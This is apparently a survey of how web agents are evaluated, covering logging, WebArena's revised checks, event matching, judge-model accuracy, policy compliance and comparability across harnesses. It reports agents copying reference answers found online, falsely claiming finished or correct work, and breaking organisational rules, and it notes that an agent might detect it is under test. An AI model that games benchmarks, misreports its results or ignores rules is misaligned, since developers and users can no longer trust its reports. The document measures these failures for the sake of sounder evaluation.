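| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 33 / 26 | 46 / 43 | 51 / 59 |
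| Qwen3.5-122B | 58 / 49 | 66 / 63 | 74 / 77 |
| OpenAI's agent (GPT-5.4) | 82 / 81 | 88 / 86 | 86 / 94 |

Chung and colleagues emphasise that the three small agents have almost the same success rate but different weaknesses, with UI-TARS best at finding the item and worst at finishing. In the results by site, UI-TARS still finds the item slightly more often than the other two, but Fara is the worst at finishing. The two sets of figures should agree, because every site has the same number of tasks.

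The differences within single sites are much larger. On the accommodation site, UI-TARS found the right listing in 52.8% of tasks but completed only 5.3% of those. In the team chat, it found the right item in 17.2% of tasks and completed 90.3% of those. A developer could not tell from its success rates, 2.8% and 15.6%, that it needs practice with booking forms on the accommodation site and with searching in the team chat.

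The agents also differed in how well they handled decoys. Without decoys, Fara found the right item in 71.5% of tasks and OpenAI's agent in 93.4%. With three decoys, Fara found it in 32.3% and OpenAI's agent in 84.2%.

To find the decisive mistake, Chung and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of the same task and looked for the last state both had reached. When the agent in a failed run then took a wrong action, the first one was most often opening a detail page (28% to 41% of cases, depending on the agent). Other runs failed because the agent acted too early, and in those runs four of the five agents most often skipped opening a detail page. This second pattern may be based on few cases, since the shares for OpenAI's agent are all multiples of 20%, which could come from as few as five skipped actions.

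WebStep counts a run as successful if the agent reached the right item and gathered enough information to act, even if it did not take the final action. Some agents stopped at that point, in some cases because of a safety rule. Counting these runs as successful may be fair to cautious agents, but the sneakers the user wanted would not have been ordered.

Another measure, information coverage, is the share of potentially useful facts that an agent came across before its final action. It is a poor guide to quality on some sites. In the team chat, all five agents had the same coverage, 41.7%, while their success rates ranged from 15.6% to 65.6%. The measure also depends on which details a page contains, so an agent may get credit for a warranty it never scrolled down to. Screenshots are needed to check whether the agent could see such details.

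### What inspections of many logs found

For the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), researchers ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They analysed 1,634 of the records from three benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses language models to search records for behaviour a researcher describes. One of the three, AssistantBench, consists of web tasks, and the others involve scientific programming and reproducing research.

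In eight AssistantBench cases, agents found the reference answer online instead of working it out, sometimes in the benchmark's own published dataset. A correct answer earns the same score either way. The logs also showed that some low scores had causes outside the agent's abilities. Across the three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, though they might have failed some of those tasks anyway.

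Agents with the same score can also pose different risks. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. A benchmark that records only success would give them zero, the same score as an agent that stopped and did nothing. Someone choosing an agent to shop for them could care more about that difference than about a few points of accuracy.

The researchers manually checked a sample of the records that Docent flagged. This helps establish how many of its findings are correct, but not how many cases it missed. A benchmark could estimate how many cases were missed by also having people read a random sample of unflagged records.

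*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues for inspecting logs as a regular part of evaluation. The logs themselves also need checking. Liu examined 2,334 of HAL's records from an airline customer-service benchmark and found that 68% contained actions by the evaluator, stored as if the agent had taken them. The evaluator had replayed the reference solution in the same environment to compute the correct final state, and this added the solution's steps to the agent's list of actions. In 58 records the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete correct sequence.

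Liu also found that HAL's general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that did not start the evaluator. Only 51% of its runs received a real score, and the rest counted as failures. Scoring those runs raised the agent's accuracy from 30% to 43% on tasks that used the database, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent designed for the benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, where the rule passes any run that leaves it untouched. On tasks that required a change, accuracy rose only from 28% to 33%.

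HAL's logging software also recorded some model calls twice, so the reported token use was exactly double the true figure in 70 of 134 runs. HAL's maintainers reproduced all three problems and added notices to the leaderboard, but had not recalculated the costs by early November 2026. The notice about costs appears on every benchmark's page, so HAL's reported costs for Online-Mind2Web may be up to double the true costs.

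### Side effects, storage and secrets

Recording can change the page the agent sees. BrowserGym, the interface by Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, adds an identifier to every element so that agents can refer to it. WebStep labels its interactive elements for testing and keeps the record of actions in the browser's local storage. The agents that Chung and colleagues tested worked from screenshots and could only click, type and scroll, so they would not have seen these additions. An agent that reads the page's code might see them and infer that it is being tested. Recording on the server avoids this problem because nothing extra reaches the browser.

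Recording can also slow a run down. The proxy by Kara and colleagues made runs roughly 10% longer, which might matter if a pop-up appears after a fixed time or a login expires. The experimenter can measure the effect by running the same agent with and without the recorder. HAL's running times can include a different delay, which occurs when many tasks run at once and a model provider limits the number of requests.

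Storage is a smaller obstacle. UI-TARS took 35 steps per task on WebStep, so one pass through the 1,800 tasks would produce about 63,000 screenshots. At half a megabyte each, they would take up roughly 32 gigabytes. Saving every image and script that a website sends could require much more.

Sharing the records is harder because a HAR file can contain passwords and session cookies, and screenshots can show names, addresses and private messages. Anyone who has the session cookies may be able to use the account without logging in. On a live website the customers and passwords may be real, whereas a replica can use invented customers and passwords that don't work anywhere else.

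Zhong and colleagues leave passwords, access keys, cookies and unedited request logs out of their public release, or replace them with information such as hashes, which are codes calculated from the original data. Someone who has the original can use its hash to check that it has not changed, but an outsider cannot use the hash to score the run again. Hashes also offer little protection for short secrets. A three-digit card security code has only 1,000 possible values, so an attacker can hash each one and compare, which makes deleting the code safer than hashing it.

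Protecting privacy can therefore prevent rescoring. If the publisher deletes the data sent with the sneaker order, nobody else can check the address. Consistent placeholders would often solve this. The publisher could replace the two addresses with "home" and "office" throughout the public trace, while the laboratory keeps the original under restricted access. Screenshots would need separate editing, because removing a name from the trace does not remove it from an image.

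### A minimum record for a shared benchmark

No source here sets out a standard record for web agent runs. The proposal below is an inference from the errors and gaps described above, drawing on the checks Liu recommends and the run information Zhong and colleagues require.

| What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Task, starting state, and versions of the model, harness, website and evaluator | Identifying what produced the score |
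| Everything the model received and returned, as far as the provider allows | Distinguishing a wrong decision from missing information |
| Every action, with a time and a label for who took it: agent, runner or evaluator | Keeping the evaluator's steps out of the agent's record |
| A screenshot after every action | Checking what the page displayed |
| A network trace, with placeholders for secrets | Finding duplicate requests and scoring the run again |
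| On replicas, the back-end state before and after the run, and events for the main steps | Confirming lasting effects and locating mistakes |
| How the run ended, and whether the evaluator ran | Separating failures from runs that nobody scored |
| Cost, counting each model reply once | Comparing prices |
| A list of anything removed before publication | Knowing which questions the public record cannot answer |

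Some items cannot be recorded for some agents and websites. The benchmark could still accept these runs if it marks which records are missing, so that readers do not take a missing record as evidence that nothing went wrong. For websites that keep their data in the browser, the benchmark would save the browser storage instead of the back-end state.

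## How success is decided

A user asked an agent to send one pair of sneakers to his office, and the agent ordered two pairs to his home. All of the common kinds of evaluator could pass this run. A program that checks the agent's final message would find the right quantity and address, because the agent misreported the order. A database query would find an order for the right shoes, and would miss the mistake unless it also counted the orders and checked the address. An evaluator that looks for an "order placed" event would find one. A judge model, which is a language model used as an evaluator, might accept the confirmation page and the agent's confident report.

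A false pass is a failed run that the evaluator accepts, and a false failure is a successful run that it rejects. The table shows a typical case of each.

| Method | What the evaluator reads | Typical false pass | Typical false failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | The agent's final answer | The agent guessed, or listed several answers including the right one | The right answer in an unexpected format |
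| Final back-end state | The site's data after the run | An unwanted change that nobody thought to check, such as a second order | A valid result the designer did not foresee, such as another suitable product |
| Event matching | A log of what happened on the site | The required events occurred, but the agent later reversed one of them | The agent reached the goal by a route that does not produce the event |
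| Judge model | Screenshots, actions and usually the agent's own text | The agent claimed a step that it never completed | The judge overlooked the evidence or added a requirement of its own |

Most benchmarks combine methods, because a database check cannot score a task that only looks up information.

### How WebArena's original checks erred

When a task asked a question, Zhou and colleagues compared the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the answer had to match the reference exactly, include certain phrases, or have the same meaning as judged by GPT-4. When a task required a change to a site, a short program found the relevant data through a database query, the site's programming interface or an element on a page, and then applied the same text comparisons. If the task was to publish a forum post, for example, the program found the latest post and checked its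 contents. Another check compared the browser's final address with the expected one.

Comparing an agent's answer with an expected answer can fail over wording. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task to find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent may correctly reply that the closest national park to Portland is Acadia National Park, but the evaluator rejects this sentence because it accepts only the park's name. Searching for the name anywhere in the answer would fix this case, but would also accept an answer that listed five parks including Acadia.

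ServiceNow describes a false pass in which the agent has to retrieve data but misunderstands the task and only opens the page containing the data. The original check passes the run because it tests only whether the agent reached that page.

Lù and colleagues measured how often such errors occur. Six experts judged 1,302 runs on five benchmarks, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with the results from the benchmarks' own rules and from judge models. The table shows the share of WebArena runs that each rated successful.

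| Agent's model | Experts | WebArena's rules | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The percentages imply that the experts counted 119 successes in 310 runs. The rules passed 81 runs, and the experts also counted 64 of those (79%) as successes. The rules therefore missed 55 successes and passed 17 failures.

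The rules also made the agents look more alike. Claude led Llama by 33 points in the experts' ratings but by only 12 under the rules. The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen. Both the rules and the judge reversed that order, but by only two or three runs, which could be chance.

The original rules are still in use and reject some successful runs. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had people review GPT-5.5's failed runs on a 165-task version of WebArena. The reviewers changed a verdict only if they found evidence on the website or in the screenshots, and did not accept the agent's own notes as proof. In each of the four settings tested, they found 9 to 14 successful runs that the evaluator had rejected. Correcting these verdicts raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the best setting, it rose from 30.91% to 38.18%.

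Allowing one version of the agent 25 steps instead of 15 appeared to lower the number of solved tasks from 49 to 43. After reviewers checked the failed runs, the counts were 58 with 15 steps and 57 with 25. Most of the apparent drop therefore came from evaluator errors, which would have misled a developer comparing the two limits. The corrected counts may still be slightly too high, because the reviewers did not check for false passes.

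### What WebArena Verified changed

*WebArena Verified*, a 2025 workshop paper by Amine El hattami and three colleagues, revised WebArena's scoring. They kept the websites, audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions, and repaired checks that did not fit the task.

Agents now have to return their answers in a fixed structure with separate fields for the kind of task (retrieving information, changing something or navigating), the outcome, and any data the user asked for. The evaluator compares the data by type. In an example from ServiceNow, an agent reports monthly order counts under the headings "Jan", "Feb" and "March", and the evaluator converts the month names to one format before comparing the answer with the reference. It can do the same with dates, amounts of money, web addresses and coordinates. The evaluator doesn't use a language model, so the same answer always gets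 the same verdict.

For impossible tasks, the original benchmark expected the catch-all answer "N/A". An agent could give this answer for the wrong reason, such as failing to find the right menu. The new structure has separate codes for cases such as missing data and denied permission. On a retrieval task, an agent that only opened the right page would fail because it would report navigation instead. But an agent that found the right numbers and reported the wrong task type would also fail, even though the user has the answer.

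According to the paper's abstract, the new version verifies the back-end state for tasks that change it. The released software instead relies on the network trace, which is weaker evidence than a database query of what the site stored.

The revision reduced false failures by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested. The abstract does not specify whether this is a relative reduction. If it is, and the same reduction applied to the runs that Lù and colleagues examined, missed successes would fall only from 55 to about 49. The abstract gives no figure for false passes.

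The results also include 95% confidence intervals and averages by template. WebArena contains many tasks made by filling different names or dates into the same template, so an agent that can handle a common template gets credit for it many times. Averaging within each template and then across templates gives every template equal weight.

A smaller version, WebArena Verified Hard, has 137 tasks in the paper but 258 in release 1.2.3 of the software, ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026). The 137-task version costs 83% less to run than the full benchmark. A published score on the "Hard subset" is therefore ambiguous unless the subset's size is given. ServiceNow's package page and quick-start guide list no scores for either version.

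### Scores under the revised rules

*Environment Maps* (Feng, Sharma and Maamari, 2026) reports the most detailed recent scores for the full set of 812 tasks. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 14.2% of them. It solved 23.3% with access to recordings of people using the sites, and 28.2% with a structured guide made from those recordings.

The 14.2% is almost the same as GPT-4's 14.41% on the original WebArena in 2023, but because the tests differed, this does not show that agents have made no progress. Feng and colleagues used a different evaluator, set a limit of 30 steps and 180 seconds, and shortened long pages. They also found that evaluators in the original style had wrongly passed some runs in which the agent made up information.

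Other teams differ in which tasks and which version of the benchmark they use. *Web$hell* (2026) leaves out 23 tasks because the Wikipedia data they need could not be downloaded, and scores the other 789. Feng and colleagues write that they excluded Wikipedia tasks, yet report results for all 812. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses the revised benchmark because its scoring is more reliable.

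*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares a browser agent with one that can call a website's programming interface directly. The second agent might place the correct order without producing the browser traffic that the revised evaluator checks for. For its 581 tasks, the study therefore uses the revised instructions but WebArena's original checks of answers and website state.

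Some scores on the original benchmark also come from modified evaluators. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports a WebArena result for which five GPT-4.1 judges voted on whether the agent's final output was correct. This may well be fairer than requiring an exact match, but a difference between this score and an older one could come from the judges rather than the agent.

### Matching events in WebPageBench

The final state of a website does not always show what the agent did to reach it. In WebPageBench, Emelyanov and colleagues score the events that a site records during the run instead of its final state. The benchmark's six mock sites are a marketplace, a bookshop, a grocery service, a rail ticket office, a hotel search and a document store.

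Each run gets its own copy of a site, with a separate address and event log. When the agent adds a product to the basket, the page logs an event with the product's identifier and the resulting quantity. There are 19 event types. The 152 tasks contain 521 conditions on these events, an average of 3.4 per task. The simplest task, adding any product to the basket, has one condition.

A condition specifies an event and the values it must have. It can require an exact value, accept any value or set a limit. Some conditions are alternatives, and only one of them has to hold. Normally a single matching event anywhere in the log is enough, but for quantities the evaluator uses the last value. If the task is to order two units and the agent later adds a third, the condition fails.

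The Event-Match Score is the share of tasks in which every condition holds. If $c_{ij}$ is 1 when condition $j$ of task $i$ holds and 0 otherwise, the score over $N$ tasks is

$$\text{EMS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{n_i} c_{ij}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of conditions in task $i$. One unmet condition makes the whole product zero.

In one of the rail tasks, the agent has to buy a ticket from Moscow to St Petersburg for one passenger at the economy fare. It could get everything else right but choose a more expensive fare.

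| Required event | Met? |
|---|---|
| Choose Moscow as the departure city | Yes |
| Choose St Petersburg as the destination | Yes |
| Choose a date | Yes |
| Choose a train | Yes |
| Choose the economy fare | No |
| Add the ticket to the basket | Yes |
| Pay successfully | Yes |

The agent meets six of the seven conditions and scores 0. Partial credit would give it 86%, which would look like a nearly perfect run even though the user has paid for the wrong ticket. An agent that stopped after choosing the cities would also score 0. Experimenters who run the benchmark can see which conditions a run met, but the published leaderboard results do not include this.

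The evaluator does not check the order of events, so it could pass runs that should fail. Suppose the agent first chooses the economy fare, then switches to the expensive one and pays. The log would still contain the economy choice, so all seven conditions could hold under the rules as described. The run would fail only if another condition, such as the one on the basket, also covered the fare. The conditions also list only events that must happen, so an agent that buys the right ticket and an unwanted second one might pass. Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could in principle produce the required events without understanding the task, and they have not tested how easy this is to exploit.

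### The same task with different controls

Event matching lets researchers change the interface without rewriting the evaluator. On the hotel site, a guest can pick dates from a pop-up calendar, an always-visible calendar or a single field for both dates, or type them in. All four methods produce the same events, so the instruction and the conditions stay the same.

People wrote 65 of the 152 tasks by hand, and the other 87 are variants of 25 of those 65. Eight kinds of control, such as date pickers, search fields and guest counters, can change, as can the colour theme (light or dark), with 33 versions in total. Only one of these changes in 82 of the variants, while the layout, year selector and button style change together in the other five.

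For harness $h$ and control $w$, Emelyanov and colleagues define the sensitivity gap

$$\Delta_{h,w} = \text{EMS}_h(D_w) - \text{EMS}_h(V_w)$$

where $D_w$ are the original tasks that have a variant of that control and $V_w$ are the variants. If an agent solved 80% of the original tasks and 60% of those with a typed date, the gap would be 20 points. This would show that the control matters, although not whether the agent failed to understand the date field or could not operate it.

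The results published so far do not separate original tasks from variants, so they include no result for any single control. It is therefore unknown whether typing a date is harder for agents than choosing one from a calendar.

The variants give hotel tasks more weight in the overall score. One hotel search appears in nine versions, and hotels make up 45 of the 152 tasks but only 8 of the 65 originals. An agent that cannot read the hotel site's results page may therefore lose points many times for one weakness. Averaging the scores for each task's versions first, as *WebArena Verified* does with templates, would remove this extra weight.

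### Claimed and confirmed completion

GPT-5.6 Luna in the OpenManus harness reported finishing every WebPageBench task but solved only 59%. This gap of 41 percentage points between claimed and confirmed completion is the largest on the leaderboard. In the OpenHands harness, the same model reported finishing 63.8% of tasks and solved 62.5%.

An agent can also solve more tasks than it reports as finished. Gemini 3.8 Flash in OpenHands reported 46.1% of tasks as finished but solved 57.2%. In 18 of its 87 successful runs, it never signalled that it was done.

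An agent's reports can be unreliable even when the gap is small, because false claims of success and unreported successes cancel out. The table lists the two errors separately for three of the 24 combinations of model and harness.

| Model and harness | Claimed | Solved | Claimed but not solved | Solved but not claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenManus | 100% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 0% |
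| GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenHands | 63.8% | 62.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, screenshots only | 49.3% | 48.0% | 11.8% | 10.5% |

The last two agents have the same gap of 1.3 points, but the Qwen agent's report was wrong in 22% of tasks and the other agent's in only 5%. A user who relies on such reports needs to know both kinds of error.

The choice of harness also changed which model scored higher. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best with OpenManus, solving 82.2% of tasks, the top score on the leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Luna did worse with OpenManus than with any of the other four harnesses. Each combination ran only once on 152 tasks, so differences of a few points could easily be chance, but the 23-point gap between the two models is too large for that.

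### How often judge models agree with people

Judge models can score runs on live websites, and they save the work of writing a check for every task. But they introduce errors of their own, which researchers describe with two measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{all passes}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct passes}}{\text{all successful runs}}$$

The most precise of the 12 judges that Lù and colleagues tested, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%. They write that such a judge wrongly marks 30% of runs as successful, but the figure is a share of the runs it passes, not of all runs. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9%.

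Dividing recall by precision gives the ratio of the measured success rate to the true one. This ratio is 0.67 for the rules and 1.19 for the judge. If an agent really solves 40% of its tasks, the measured rate would be about 27% with the rules and about 48% with the judge.

Many of the judges' mistakes came from trusting the agent. One task asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened a product from the first row but said it was the right one, and the judge, which had no screenshot, accepted this. Another task was to buy the cheapest suitable cereal. The agent found it and put it in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. Side effects were even harder to judge. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported that an agent had done something unnecessary and potentially harmful, the experts agreed in only about 7% of cases.

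Judge models can also compare two agents. In *BrowserArena* (2025), people submitted their own tasks for live websites and voted for the agent that had done better. Models that can process images made choices that differed significantly from the people's.

### Newer judge models

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a judge called the Universal Verifier. It first writes a list of criteria based only on the task, so the agent's behaviour cannot influence them. It then rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, examines the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and searches separately for side effects such as an unrequested warranty.

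Its developers had found that lists of criteria written by a model often contain requirements the user never mentioned. They estimate that better criteria accounted for about half of the improvement during development.

They compared it with the judge from WebVoyager and with WebJudge, which Xue and colleagues developed for Online-Mind2Web. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for 140 runs labelled by the research team and the second for 106 runs labelled by outside annotators.

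| Judge | Model | Failed runs that it passed | Successful runs that it failed | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% | 0.31 / 0.13 |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% | 0.43 / 0.36 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% | 0.44 / 0.26 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% | 0.33 / 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% | 0.64 / 0.58 |

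Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because the published figures imply that only 17 of the 106 runs labelled by outside annotators were successful. A judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with the annotators 84% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

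The Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 is about as high as the agreement between annotators, which was 0.53 to 0.57, and clearly better than the older judges' kappa. A newer model alone does not explain the improvement, because when the older judges used GPT-5.2, they passed fewer failed runs but also rejected more successful ones.

The false pass rates of 1% and 8% make the judge look more reliable than it is. The lower figure comes from the runs that the developers used to improve the judge. On the other runs, the judge wrongly passed about 7 of 89 failures and correctly passed about 12 successes, so more than a third of its passes were wrong. Its estimate of the success rate was still close, at 18% against a true 16%, because its false passes and false failures nearly cancelled out. A benchmark could tolerate such errors in an average, but they would be too frequent for a developer who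 trains an agent on the runs that the judge passed.

After seeing the judge's reasoning, the annotators revised 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. The reasoning may have revealed mistakes they had missed, or they may have deferred to the judge, and the experiment does not separate these explanations.

Experts can also disagree about what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines, which are strict about side effects. If they are right, some of the successes that WebArena's rules missed may have been failures, but 30 runs are too few to estimate how many.

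### Why a judge's error rate does not carry over to other agents

Measuring a judge's error rate once is probably not enough to correct its scores, because the rate probably differs between agents. Rosset and colleagues compared WebJudge's verdicts on Online-Mind2Web with those of the Universal Verifier. Of the runs that the Universal Verifier marked as failures, WebJudge passed 23% when the agent was the small model Fara-7B and 49% when it was GPT-5. This may be because a better agent's failures look more like successes. The exact rates are uncertain because the Universal Verifier is also a judge model, and its verdicts were used as the reference instead of human ones.

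Lenient judging can also hide progress. On WebVoyager's tasks, Fara-7B scored 74.6% and GPT-5 scored 90.6% under the original judge, a difference of 16 points. Under the Universal Verifier, they scored 37.9% and 71.0%, a difference of 33 points.

The Universal Verifier scores an agent's conduct and the task's outcome separately, to distinguish the agent's mistakes from obstacles on the website. An agent that finds the right product but cannot add it to the basket without a login gets full marks for conduct but fails on outcome. GPT-5 succeeded in 64.9% of Online-Mind2Web tasks when judged on conduct and 48.6% when judged on outcome. The conduct score is more useful for comparing agents on sites that block some of them, and the outcome score is more useful to a user who wants to know whether the agent will complete the task.

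### Success that breaks a rule

An agent can complete a task in a way that its user or employer would not accept. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) counts a run as successful only if the agent completes the task and follows the rules that apply. The benchmark has 375 tasks in GitLab, the back office of an online shop, and a program for managing customer data. The tasks have 3,057 rules in total, about eight each.

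The rules cover six areas, including asking for consent before irreversible actions, staying within permitted parts of the site and not inventing data. If they conflict, the organisation's rules come before the user's preferences, and those come before the task. For example, if a company requires all new GitLab projects to be private, an agent that makes one public at the user's request has broken a rule. The agent receives all applicable rules with every page description, so it cannot fail for lack of information.

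Let $C_t$ be 1 if the agent completes task $t$ and 0 otherwise, and let $V_t$ be the number of rules it breaks. Completion under policy over $T$ tasks is

$$\text{CuP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t \cdot \mathbf{1}[V_t = 0]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the agent broke no rules and 0 otherwise. The three agents tested completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule. In other words, 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation.

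Completion under policy was 18.2% for tasks with one rule and 7.1% for those with five or more. The drop may come entirely from the additional opportunities to break a rule, although Levy and colleagues take it as evidence that agents cannot handle many rules at once. The share of tasks completed, whether or not the agents complied, hardly depended on the number of rules. If it was about 24% throughout, the agents complied in roughly three quarters of the tasks they completed with one rule and about 29% of those they completed with five or more. With five independent rules and the same chance of breaking each as in the single-rule tasks, they would comply in $0.75^5$, or about 24%, of the tasks they completed.

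An agent can also appear compliant because it is not very capable. The WebVoyager agent's score fell only from 12.8% to 10.3%, which Levy and colleagues explain by saying that it rarely reached a point where the rules applied. The harmless partner tasks in WebTrap Farm address the same problem for attacks.

Checking whether an agent followed the rules can also introduce errors. The evaluator decides whether an agent asked for consent by comparing its message with a template, allowing small differences in wording. An agent that asks in quite different words might be counted as acting without permission.

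The results are a poor guide to current agents. All three agents used GPT-4o, and Levy and colleagues tested no commercial agents. They counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, although they write elsewhere that they ran the whole set only once per agent. When they required the agent to succeed and follow the rules in all three attempts, scores fell to between 2% and 5%.

Completion under policy also ignores the harm done in failed runs. An agent that deletes the wrong customer record and one that gives up at once both score 0. Levy and colleagues therefore also report a risk ratio, which is the number of violations in each area divided by the number of rules in that area. This ratio includes failed runs. For the sneaker order, a benchmark would need both measures to distinguish an agent that bought nothing from one that sent two pairs to the wrong address.

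## Making results from different studies comparable

If one laboratory reports that its agent solves 60% of WebArena tasks and another reports 52%, the first agent may be better, but the laboratories may also have used different tasks, allowed different numbers of steps or shown their agents different information.

### What has to match

Papers that report results on the same benchmark may use different tasks. *SkillAny* (2026) uses 764 of WebArena's 812 tasks, leaving out those that involve several sites so that skills learned on one site cannot help on another. *SynWeaver* (2026) keeps one task from each of WebArena's 241 templates and also drops the multi-site tasks, which leaves 226. *WebATLAS* (2025) uses the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, partly because humans completed only 78% of the original set. That is a weak reason, because people can fail a possible task by misreading the instructions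 or overlooking something.

Each selection may suit its own study, but the scores are not comparable. *SkillAny* at least lists its tasks by number, so a team with saved results for all 812 tasks can calculate its own score on the same 764.

The table lists the conditions that two studies have to share or state.

| Condition | What to state | How studies differ |
|---|---|---|
| Websites | Software versions and starting data | *TimeWarp* has the same 231 goals on six versions of each site |
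| Tasks | Version and task numbers | Between 165 and 812 tasks under WebArena's name |
| Model | Exact checkpoint, dates of the runs, reasoning setting | Two versions of GPT-4o under one name |
| Harness | Code version and all prompts | *Surfer 2* adds prompts for particular categories |
| Observations | Screenshot, DOM, accessibility tree or plain text | WebShop's models read text, its human shoppers ordinary pages |
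| Actions | Clicks, program code, direct calls to a site's programming interface | BrowserGym allows a fixed list of actions or free Python code |
| Limits | Steps, time and money per task | 15 or 30 steps for the same tasks |
| Retries | Which failures lead to a new attempt | Levy and colleagues accepted one success in three attempts |
| Evaluator | Version, and model if it is a judge | Fixed rules, or a vote by five judge models |
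| Runs | Number of complete runs and their spread | Emelyanov and colleagues ran each combination once |

Studies set different step limits on the same benchmark. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* allows 15 steps on both the basic WorkArena tasks and MiniWoB, while BrowserGym suggests 30 for the WorkArena tasks and 10 for MiniWoB. On WebArena Verified, *Web$hell* allows 50 turns and an hour per task, while Feng and colleagues allowed 30 steps and three minutes.

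What the harness shows the model can matter even more. *Web$hell* compares four interfaces on WebArena Verified with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and the same turn limit. The model solved 26.4% of the tasks with an interface that stores cleaned page text, about 58% with two others, and 67.9% with the one *Web$hell* introduces. Cleaned text often lacks the buttons and input fields an agent needs, which probably explains most of the low score.

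Studies that name the same model may also have used different checkpoints. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues measured 31.4% for GPT-4o on WebArena, compared with 23.5% in an earlier study with a similar agent and an older checkpoint. They suggest that the model had become better at reasoning, or that parts of the benchmark had entered its training data. They had also changed the harness to let the model reread all its earlier reasoning, so the comparison cannot separate these three possible causes.

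### BrowserGym and AgentLab

BrowserGym gives different benchmarks one interface for starting a task, reading a page and acting on it. Each task has two functions. One of them, "setup", opens the starting page, logs in if needed and returns the goal. The agent then receives an observation that contains the goal, the open tabs, the DOM, the accessibility tree, a screenshot and any error from its last action.

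After carrying out the agent's action, BrowserGym calls the second function, "validate", which checks the page, the database or the agent's message and returns a reward. If the task is not over, the agent receives a new observation. A developer only has to write the part that turns an observation into an action, so the same agent can run on MiniWoB, WebArena and WorkArena.

For each benchmark, BrowserGym suggests a set of actions, a step limit and a number of random starting configurations. Researchers don't have to follow these suggestions, so two teams can both truthfully report that they used BrowserGym even if one gave its agent screenshots and twice as many steps as the other.

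AgentLab, the companion program, runs the experiments. It records the versions of the benchmark, the software packages and the operating system, and can add each result to a shared journal. It can also replay an old run's actions on the same task and show how the model's input has changed. If the shop had raised the price of the sneakers, the comparison would show the new price. The first few steps are the most informative, because the two runs may diverge after an early difference.

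Freezing every software version would make results easier to reproduce, but Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues point out that it would also keep out bug fixes and security updates. Recording the versions is a compromise that lets a researcher trace a changed score to a changed package.

AgentLab relaunches a task up to three times after a system failure, such as a server that does not respond. It also gives the model up to four attempts to produce a reply in the required format. Both rules are reasonable if every agent gets the same treatment. But repeating a task because the agent failed it would inflate the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts with a probability of $1 - 0.4^3$, or about 94%.

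A common harness can also make a model look worse than it is. On AssistantBench, the best model in AgentLab's general-purpose agent scored 6.9%, while the top entry on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 27%. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues explain that they had not designed their agent for searching the web. Their scores are useful for comparing models inside that agent, but not for estimating how well each model could do in a better one.

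### CUBE and its four layers

BrowserGym covers only tasks in a browser. *CUBE* (Lacoste, Gontier and colleagues, 2026), short for Common Unified Benchmark Environments, proposes a standard for all kinds of agent benchmark. Several of the researchers had also worked on BrowserGym.

The proposed common standard is meant to reduce the "integration tax". Platforms for running agents have their own interfaces, so connecting five benchmarks to four platforms can take 20 separate connectors. With the standard, each benchmark and each platform needs only one, for a total of nine. The standard has four layers.

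| Layer | What it defines | In the sneaker task |
|---|---|---|
| Task | How to list actions, carry them out, evaluate and reset | The agent presses "Buy" and the runner requests the reward |
| Benchmark | How to list tasks, start them and manage shared websites | The shop starts once, and each task gets its own address |
| Package | How to install the benchmark, and what hardware it needs | The package states how much memory the shop requires |
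| Registry | Version, licences, hardware and warnings | A researcher finds the shop and reads about its legal status |

The task layer combines two existing interfaces. Its commands for listing and using actions come from the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting language models to tools. An agent can therefore start a slow search and do something else while it waits. The commands for resetting a task and returning a reward come from Gym, an older interface for training agents.

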